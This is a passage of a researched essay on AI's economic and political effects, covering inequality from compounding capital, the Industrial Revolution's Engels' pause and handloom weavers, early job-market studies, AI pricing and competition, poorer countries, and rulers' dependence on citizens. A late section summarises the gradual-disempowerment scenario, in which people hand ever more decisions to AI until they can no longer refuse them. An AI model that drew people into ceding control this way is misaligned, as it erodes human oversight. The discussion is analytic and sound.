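The smaller saver gets much richer, and her annual spending rises from $10,000 to about $67,000 by year 20. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, so they have no net wealth to compound.

Trammell and Patel have some evidence that returns will differ. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only large investors can easily buy into them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But better financial services could let small savers pool their money and invest in the same companies. If both savers in the example earned 25% and reinvested four-fifths, the ratio would stay at 10.

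*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* disputes the premises, arguing that labor's share of income would fall to almost zero, rather than 30%, only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or capital accumulated without limit. This matters less for the first step, since income would be very unequal even with a labor share of 5%. It matters more for the second, because if the economy still needs people for something important, extra capital will earn less and less, and the old correction will return.

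Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay, replies that the labor share falls towards zero in all the standard models once automation is advanced enough. As its title suggests, there may be an exception, since rich people might spend more on human work as a luxury. Even a weak preference for it could matter a lot. If the owners in year 20 of the earlier table spent 5% of their $1,534 on services from people, workers would receive about $77, more than the $60 they started with.

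In *Dos Capital*, Zvi finds several of the essay's assumptions unlikely, including that the world will become stable enough for families to pass on their wealth indefinitely and that it will continue to support humanity at all. If he is right, today's fortunes may not last, but people without capital would not necessarily be safer.

Inequality could grow a great deal even without compounding. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now and still predicts that income inequality will rise, because income shifts from labor, which everyone has, to capital, which few people own. If all income were distributed in proportion to today's net worth, the bottom half of US households would receive 2.3% of it. Suppose, for illustration, that they now receive 15%. The economy would have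 to grow to about 6.5 times its current size before their income returned to its present level, which would take a little over 11 years at Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18%. Households with no wealth would still have no income unless someone gave it to them.

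## What do the Industrial Revolution and the job market so far show?

In the models from the last two sections, output can grow for years while most people's pay stands still. Britain may have gone through such a period in the early nineteenth century, although historians dispute how much of the gain workers missed. Direct evidence about AI covers only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It shows fewer jobs for young people in some occupations but no general loss of work.

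### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period from 1780 to 1840 after him in *Engels' pause* (2009). By Allen's figures, output per British worker rose by 46% in those years, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The table gives his yearly growth rates.

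| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. New machines made workers more productive, but using them required mills, canals and housing for growing towns. In his model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is only about 0.2, so adding one is of little use without adding the other. Capital therefore earned a high return, which rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the 1850s.

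Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital had to come from owners. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their profits and landlords 13.8% of their rents. As profits grew from 23.3% of national income to 47.1%, the country saved more:

1780: 0.196 × 23.3% + 0.138 × 21.4% ≈ 7.5% of national income

1860: 0.196 × 47.1% + 0.138 × 8.5% ≈ 10.4% of national income

By the mid-nineteenth century, there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. When Allen removed population growth from his simulation, the pause in wage growth almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth can't be the whole cause, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

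Other historians have estimated wages differently. These are four estimates of how much real wages grew between 1780 and 1840:

| Estimate | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's wages and a revised price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, also lowered the estimate of growth in output per worker from 46% to about 39%. With Clark's wage series, wage growth then doesn't fall short of growth in output per worker over the whole period. Allen thinks Clark's price index is flawed, and he finds a smaller pause in wage growth even in Clark's data. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series either, but he still rejects the idea that employers took most of the gain.

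Crafts's argument depends on which prices are used to adjust wages. Workers spent their pay on goods such as food and rent, while Britain produced more and more cheap cotton cloth for export. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27% when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but by 40% when adjusted for the prices of what the country produced. The second figure is almost as high as the growth in output per worker, which was 44%. The labor share depends on the second measure, and Crafts finds that it rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44.4%. Crafts concludes that capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landlords.

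Crafts thinks wages grew slowly because productivity also grew slowly. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine.

The evidence that living standards rose slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence that owners took the gains. Even by Crafts's figures, the average worker could buy only 14% more in 1830 than in 1770.

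### The handloom weavers

Averages don't show what happened to people whose work the machines took over. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the cotton weavers who worked on handlooms, usually at home. Machines transformed spinning first, cutting the work needed to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by 1795. The abundance of cheap yarn suddenly raised demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up the trade.

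In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018), Allen argues that weavers' high earnings during the boom also made it profitable to develop power looms, even fairly inefficient ones. Weavers' average pay fell from £1 a week in 1806 to about £0.41 in 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820.

Power looms can't explain all of this early fall in weavers' pay, because in 1820 Britain had about 14,000 of them and 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers probably kept entering the trade and pushing pay down. The spinners had moved into weaving when machines couldn't yet do it, but machines later took over that work too.

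Few weavers could move again. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 54 in 1840, when average wages were at last rising steadily, and many died before then.

### Why wages eventually rose

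A worker's pay depends more on how much one more worker would add than on average output. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a mill makes the same amount with four power looms and two attendants. Output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 50. But an eleventh handloom weaver would have added 10 pieces, while a third attendant would add almost nothing because the mill has no loom for him.

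In Allen's account, this problem resolves after a delay, because owners invest their profits in more looms, which need more attendants, and employers then have to compete for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think nothing guarantees this, because owners may buy machines that need ever fewer people. They argue that workers gained after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks for people, such as design, repair and clerical work, and because wider voting rights and trade unions gave workers more power. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson regard both the kind of technology and the way factories treated people as choices that could have been different.

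New tasks and investment explain the timing of wage growth better than workers' political power does. Weavers prospered in the 1790s without votes or unions because employers needed them. Average wages began to rise steadily around 1840, but Parliament did not give many urban working men the vote until 1867 or fully legalize unions until 1871. Politics probably did more to shorten working hours, improve safety and limit child labor than to raise wages, though it may have helped wages keep up with productivity later in the century.

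Even Ricardo, who devised the theory of comparative advantage, changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his main book, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labor does, there would be no demand for labor. The claim that wages follow productivity after a delay depends on the assumption that machines will never do all of that work.

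### What carries over to AI

The weavers' experience shows that a technology can enrich a country and still ruin people who are good at their jobs. It also suggests that moving to a safer occupation may help only for a while. A programmer who retrains as an electrician could end up like a spinner who took up weaving, if capable robots arrive soon afterwards.

AI is spreading much faster than power looms did. Power looms took about twenty years to grow in number from 2,400 to 100,000, while AI reached over a billion users within four years of ChatGPT's release. If the gains also come faster, fewer people will die before they benefit. But a trade can shrink fairly painlessly over thirty years, as older workers retire and young people choose other work, and five years is too short for that.

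AI also affects far more kinds of work at once. Textiles, metals and machine-making provided only 13.4% of British jobs even in 1851, according to Crafts. About 62% of American workers are in the cognitive occupations that Korinek and colleagues treat as exposed to AI. Displaced office workers would therefore have fewer unaffected office jobs to move into.

Today's workers have more protection. They can vote and join unions, and most rich countries pay unemployment benefits and pensions. A government could start compensating displaced workers much sooner than Britain's did, though it might not choose to.

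The largest uncertainty is whether AI will create new tasks for people. Even during Engels' pause, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations grew from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Machines of the time could weave cloth, but people still had to keep the accounts of the firms that sold it. AI may be able to do many of the new jobs it creates, in which case the recovery after 1840 is a poor guide to AI's effects.

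### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up, then compared employment in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service staff, with employment in the other three.

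In the first version of their paper, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Their revisions put the fall at 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. The latest figure isn't directly comparable with the first two, which adjust for changes at each firm. By the latest method, which doesn't, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

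The 19% is not a fall in employment. Among workers aged 22 to 25, exposed jobs fell by about 11% after November 2022 and less exposed jobs grew by about 10%:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Such a gap can appear even if nobody is out of work. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%. Some of this has probably happened, but it can't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2% while employment of every older age group grew.

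Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Both findings point towards AI as a cause.

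Other findings weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT's release, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

### Studies that found little

Denmark's records allow a more direct test because researchers can link surveys about AI use to each person's earnings. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people who took up chatbots and those who didn't. Users saved an average of only 3% of their time, and the study ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. A revision titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* ruled out effects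 larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers had reorganized work and created new tasks, such as checking AI's output, but this had not changed average pay.

Karger and colleagues note in their review of this research that early-career employment also fell in Denmark, but the fall was not linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. AI could still be a cause, because a firm might stop hiring in anticipation of AI it hasn't yet adopted. The results also only run to late 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unaided.

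Karger and colleagues also describe an American study by Gimbel and colleagues (2025), which found that the mix of occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable. This is compatible with the ADP results. If young workers in exposed jobs normally make up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them is less than 0.6% of all jobs, which is hard to see in national figures.

Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Average wages can rise even when firms employ fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has five juniors earning $50,000 and five seniors earning $100,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, its average wage rises from $75,000 to $81,250, although nobody has had a raise.

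The newest study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used a monthly government survey to check whether unemployment among recent US graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. It did not, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. Graduates who can't find office work may be taking other jobs, which would harm their careers without making them unemployed.

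National totals also look stable. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people U.S. employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that building data centers has added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend.

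The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it. The count also leaves out people whom firms never hired, and the ADP data suggest that most of the effect on young workers came from reduced hiring.

### Why small effects fit both futures

In this invented example, AI has eliminated 0.2% of jobs by the end of 2025. On one path the total grows by 0.2 percentage points a year, and on the other it doubles every year.

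| End of year | Steady growth | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2027 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The paths are identical until the end of 2026, and the difference in 2027 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment. Nearly all of the divergence comes later, as in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Also, only about a quarter of US businesses use AI so far, according to Fortune, and a major technology can take a long time to affect the whole economy, as steam power did.

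Small effects so far are still some evidence for a modest future. Suppose someone thinks modest and large change equally likely. She would have expected effects this small by late 2026 with a 95% chance if change is going to be modest and a 70% chance if it is going to be large. Her probability of modest change should then rise from 50% to about 58%:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

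### What to watch

The most useful measures to watch are those that would change early if job losses spread beyond entry-level workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly updates data on employment by age and exposure to AI, so anyone can follow several of these measures. The thresholds below are rough judgments.

| Measure | Latest reading | Sign of large change by mid-2028 |
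|---|---|---|
| Employment gap between exposed and other jobs, ages 35 to 49 | No gap comparable to that of young workers | A gap of 5% or more |
| How firms cut exposed jobs | Mostly by hiring less | Mostly by layoffs |
| Base pay in exposed jobs | Little change | Two years of decline relative to other jobs |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | Above 6% while the economy is growing |
| Labor share | 53%, a record low | A further fall of three points |

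A gap among experienced workers would be the strongest sign, because employers have less reason to replace people whose knowledge comes from practice. The gap should also appear in national surveys, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Unemployment above 6% would be informative only if the economy were growing, because an ordinary recession could also push it that high.

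None of these measures shows whether displaced workers recover. That requires following the same people for several years to see how many find work, how long it takes and what they earn. Britain had no mass unemployment in 1820, but hundreds of thousands of weavers were working for less than half their former pay. Employment figures can miss such losses today too, because an accountant who loses her job and takes one in a shop still counts as employed.

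## Can people gain through lower prices, and would poorer countries share in it?

The accountant who now works in a shop earns less than she did, but AI may have made some things she buys cheaper. Most people are both workers and consumers, so they can lose in one role while gaining in the other.

### A household budget

For every $100 an invented household spends, $30 goes on services that AI could provide, such as tutoring and tax advice, $35 on rent and $35 on everything else. AI then halves the price of the services, so the same purchases cost $85. Wages fall by 10%, which leaves the household with $90:

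$90 ÷ $85 ≈ 1.06

It can buy about 6% more than before, despite the pay cut. Now suppose that rent also rises by a fifth, from $35 to $42. The same purchases cost $92:

$90 ÷ $92 ≈ 0.98

The gain has become a loss of about 2%. Households that save $15 on services can offer more for a home, and where builders can't add homes, part of the saving goes to rent, even if landlords don't use AI. In this example, landlords collect $7 of the $15.

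Each halving of a service's price also saves less than the one before. A second halving would save the household only $7.50, and even free services would save it only $30 in total. If the household lost half its income, it would have $50 to buy things that cost at least $70, so low prices for AI services alone could not make up for the loss.

### What innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how much of the value of new technology goes to innovators, the people and companies that introduce it. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. By his central estimate, innovators at first keep about 7% of the value of an improvement. He assumed this share then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea, which leaves less than 1% after ten years. Over the whole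 life of an innovation, innovators keep about 2.2% of its value, or between 1.3% and 3.3% under his other assumptions. Most of the rest reaches buyers through lower prices.

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so owners of capital received much more than 2.2% of the gains. Buyers also include the rich, who spend more and so gain more when prices fall. His estimate therefore doesn't show how the gains were divided between owners and workers, and it is compatible with models in which nearly all the extra income goes to capital.

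Nordhaus used the estimate to question the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Technology companies had gained nearly $6 trillion in value, which made sense only if innovators could keep at least half of the value they created. At 7%, the justified gain was about $410 billion. Investors who pay high prices for AI companies today also expect large and lasting profits. If they are right, customers will get a smaller share of the value than they did in the past.

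### What people would accept to give up AI

Many people use AI without paying, so sales figures miss much of its value. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the value, as Nordhaus would have expected.

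The median was only $11.40 a month, so half of users would give up AI for less than about $137 a year. By comparison, a worker on $60,000 whose pay falls by 10% loses $6,000. The average is much higher than the median because some users value AI very highly, and 12% of respondents refused even $500. The choices were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. In a later update, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

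These figures cover only people's direct use of AI. They leave out what customers might save when law firms or insurers use AI to cut their costs, and those savings could eventually matter more.

### If one company supplied the AI

Suppose a firm can replace $100 of staff time with AI that costs its supplier $10 to run. If several suppliers compete, the price falls towards $10, and the firm's rivals will push it to pass the saving on to customers. A supplier with no competitors could charge $95. The staff would still lose their work, but prices for customers would hardly change.

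*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a "double harm" to displaced workers, whose real wages fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again if the supplier raises its price. That increase pushes up consumer prices, but the old jobs don't come back as long as AI remains cheaper than staff. The supplier in the model charges firms both for access and for each use, so if a government caps one fee, the supplier will raise the other.

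Lehr and Restrepo (2025) used US data to study how a socially minded AI company should set its prices. They found that prices close to the cost of running AI are best for overall welfare, but higher prices in the short run can protect low-income workers from displacement. The two results are consistent if a high price protects workers only when it leads firms to keep them.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives reasons to expect few suppliers of leading AI models. Training one is expensive, and a company can spread that cost over more customers as it grows. But competition has been strong so far, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American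 open-weight model was 177 days behind. A company that develops a new ability may therefore have only three to six months before customers can get something similar elsewhere.

Measures of how much open-weight models matter seem to conflict:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | Up from 31% to 78% in a year |
| Share of spending on OpenRouter | Just over a quarter |
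| US businesses on the payments platform Ramp that use open-source or Chinese models | 3.6% |
| Share of budgets at which an open-weight model is the best buy | Down from 41% in June to 3% in October 2026 |

The first two figures come from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the third from Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), and the last from Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). OpenRouter's share is much higher than Ramp's partly because its customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily.

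Open-weight models may be lowering prices despite the fall from 41% to 3%. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that they can set prices without winning customers. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, and Roytburg reports that the average price American businesses paid for AI fell by 41% between March and September 2026.

Average prices exaggerate how much cheaper a given model has become, because many businesses switched to simpler models. The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% in eleven months, but much of the growth in usage came from AI agents that reread the same material many times, which costs little. Some prices rose. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5, and Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu raised its prices by 83%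 in early 2026.

Low prices may also depend on investors' willingness to cover losses. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would spend about $14 billion more than it earned in 2026. If the leading companies raise their prices, customers can still run open-weight models they have already downloaded. That limits how far prices for existing abilities can rise, but developers could stop releasing new open-weight models.

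### Chips, power and land

Open-weight models still need chips and electricity, so even a free model is expensive to run when computing power is short. Alphabet said in mid-2026 that it could not meet demand, and Amazon expected its own shortage to last through 2027, according to Tunguz. The shortage should ease as companies add chips, unless demand keeps growing faster than supply.

Power grids are slow to expand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes housing projects in West London whose developers learned that they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, partly because data centers had taken the available capacity. A study for Virginia's legislature estimated that growing demand, mostly from data centers, could raise a typical household's electricity costs by $14 to $37 a month. Even the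 low estimate is more than the $11.40 a month that AI is worth to the median American user.

Nobody can make more land in the center of a city, so landowners there could keep collecting part of what households save on other things. Building more densely would reduce this and, if people still had jobs, so would remote work.

### The IMF's two futures

Countries, like households, can gain from cheap AI while losing income. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a December 2025 workshop where the International Monetary Fund (IMF) explored this. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios, first with current policies and then with government responses. Both scenarios assume that by the early 2030s AI and robots can do most mental and physical work, but they differ in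 how quickly the technology spreads.

| With current policies | Uneven diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| What governs adoption | Regulation, public resistance and weak infrastructure slow it | Firms adopt quickly under few rules |
| Growth | Higher, but very different between industries | Higher still |
| Jobs | Young workers lose most, while licenses and unions protect older ones | Losses across the economy |
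| Factories and investment | Local laws and energy supplies shape where they go | They move faster to well-prepared countries |
| Public finances | Slow, lasting pressure | Tax revenue from wages falls as welfare costs rise |

Participants expected rich countries to gain most in both scenarios, above all the United States, where the main AI companies are. Poorer countries would also grow, but by less, because they have weaker power supplies, fewer trained people and less money to invest.

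These are the judgments of a small group, without probabilities or growth figures for each country. Barhoumi and colleagues call the uneven scenario the "baseline", but it assumes AI will advance as fast as AI company leaders predict, which is much faster than most economists expect. Neither scenario covers a world in which AI itself improves slowly.

Many governments depend heavily on taxes on wages. If people earn less, a government can tax companies more, but companies can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. Participants thought the problem would be worst in countries that buy AI services from abroad. Job losses also weaken pensions and health insurance funded by payroll contributions, because contributions fall just as more people need help. People without jobs may also lose their right to that help. In many poorer countries, most workers have informal jobs and already lack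 this protection.

### When the profits go abroad

Suppose insurers in a small country pay clerks $100 million a year to process claims. A foreign company offers to do the work with AI for $60 million. The insurers save $40 million, and the clerks find other jobs that pay them $50 million in total. The country's income from these sources falls from $100 million to $90 million, although every insurer made a sensible choice.

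If competition pushed the price of the AI down to $20 million, the insurers would save $80 million and the country would have $130 million. In this example, the country gains whenever the clerks' new earnings exceed what it pays abroad for the AI, so it needs both cheap AI and useful work for the people AI displaces. Athey and Scott Morton reach a similar conclusion and suggest that governments could help displaced workers move into teaching, nursing and care.

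The government loses too. If it taxes wages at 20%, its revenue from the clerks falls from $20 million to $10 million. It can tax the insurers' savings, but it can tax little of the AI company's profits. Rich countries could face the same problem, as Britain does in its government's Transformation Economy scenario.

### Exports without cheap labor

South Korea and China grew rich partly by making goods for wealthier countries. Low wages attracted factories, factory work raised skills and incomes, and firms moved on to more advanced products. Automation could close this route even if wages in poor countries stay low.

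In this invented example, a jacket takes two hours to sew. Labor costs $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, so sewing the jacket costs $40 or $4. Shipping adds $3 to the imported jacket, bringing it to $7. If a robot can sew the jacket in the rich country for $6, the factory moves there. Workers in the poor country would have to accept less than $1.50 an hour to win the work back. A manufacturer could also put the robot in the poor country, but low wages would no longer be a reason to do so, and reliable electricity might matter more.

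Call centers and other office services are at risk sooner, because replacing them doesn't require robots. Athey and Scott Morton also doubt that poorer countries could make up for lost jobs by using AI to export more. If producers everywhere adopt AI at once, the prices of their exports may fall.

### The case that poorer countries gain most

Where doctors are scarce, many patients who could use AI advice would otherwise see no doctor. AI can therefore improve care without putting anyone out of work. The benefit per patient may also be larger than in a rich country, where AI would mostly make existing care cheaper. The same argument applies to teaching and farming.

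The best evidence in medicine comes from Nairobi. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI system that warned them of likely mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But the study found no clear difference in how many patients later felt better, and OpenAI stood to gain from a good result.

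In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, also published in 2025, secondary school students used an AI tutor in teacher-guided after-school English lessons for six weeks. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

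AI advice can reach many farmers, but there is less evidence on how it affects harvests. India's government sent monsoon forecasts made with AI to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones, even without a signal. Such a model also keeps profits from going abroad, because farmers pay nothing per use once they have downloaded it.

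The loss of export jobs is still mostly a forecast, while these studies measure actual benefits. But those benefits are modest so far compared with the gains from decades of export growth, which raised incomes in South Korea many times over. AI might give a farmer's daughter better schooling and medical care, but also prevent the opening of the factory or call center that would have hired her.

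## Would people keep political influence if their labor mattered less?

A government that pays for a child's schooling usually gets some of its money back, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, governments would lose this reason to spend money on people. Several writers argue that people would also lose their main way to press for that spending. If they are right, governments might not make transfers like the one Korinek and colleagues calculated, which would take 9% of GDP to restore office workers' income.

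### How being needed gives people power

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This gave people leverage, because they could strike, leave or refuse to fight.
3. AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, and taxes on the companies that own them could replace taxes on wages.
4. The people who control AI would then have less reason to share its benefits, and everyone else would have little means of making them.

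Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can vote leaders out or threaten them with revolt. Technology companies, for example, have offered programmers free meals and laundry because rivals wanted to hire the same people. Drago and Laine also argue that schools might lose their funding even if parents still want human teachers, because a state with no use for skilled workers gains nothing financially by training them. This is their answer to the common claim that such demand will keep some jobs safe.

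They also describe how weapons have changed who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell as large armies of foot soldiers replaced the elite. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change by giving a few people an army without soldiers.

Doing necessary work has never been enough to give people political power. Medieval peasants grew all the food but had little power, because they were scattered and mostly illiterate. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Fernando Borretti concludes that a group has power if it can coordinate and can threaten to use force or to stop doing vital work. About 80% of the French economy is services, yet truck drivers and dock workers can bring the country to a halt, and he thinks office workers benefit from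 that leverage too.

The worry also applies to futures without mass unemployment. If displaced workers became fitness instructors, personal chefs and craft brewers, they might earn a good living, but essential work would continue even if they all went on strike. Borretti admits that part of his reasoning is hard to falsify, because countries could stay democratic until machines do all the vital work without contradicting it.

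### Who loses power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system planning it. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours describes how this could begin in its own *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm replaces its traders with AI that outperforms them, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Both do well, so their rivals copy them, and each competitor has a reason to leave a little more to AI. Eventually people might approve decisions that they no longer understand and could not safely refuse.

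In *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful people keep control, at least for a while, and stop needing everyone else. A president or the head of an AI company would gain power in this account but eventually lose it in Kulveit's. People who live on wages and benefits would lose out in both accounts. Spreading control of AI among more people would help if the danger is a small elite, but much less if competition led all of those people to hand their decisions to AI.

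### States that live from oil

Drago and Laine named their idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a productive population to tax. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares, large wealth gaps and poor records on democracy.

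Political scientists disagree about whether oil helps keep countries authoritarian. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some kinds of corruption. But bad government may also make a country dependent on oil, because other industries avoid badly governed countries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tried to rule out such explanations by following countries from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that natural resources promote authoritarianism. Andersen and Ross replied that oil did hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that foreign oil companies had kept. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends largely on whether the state collects the revenue.

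Much of this evidence is about dictatorships that survive rather than democracies that fail. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, counts both Norway and Botswana as successes. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, only a year after independence, but it had an older tradition of public assemblies where people could criticize their chiefs. Many economists think such institutions helped it use the diamond money well.

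Dictatorships also differ in how well their citizens live. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, although *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, states that they do, along with most Venezuelans. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s.

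| Child deaths per 1,000 births | Early 1970s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect most plots early and use drones against an uprising.

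AI could have worse effects than oil, because oil states still need soldiers and officials, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. But the United States, which has the most successful AI companies, was a democracy long before it had them, as Norway was before it had oil. The comparison is much less reassuring for people in China, whose government already rules without competitive elections and might need its citizens even less.

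### Voting without working

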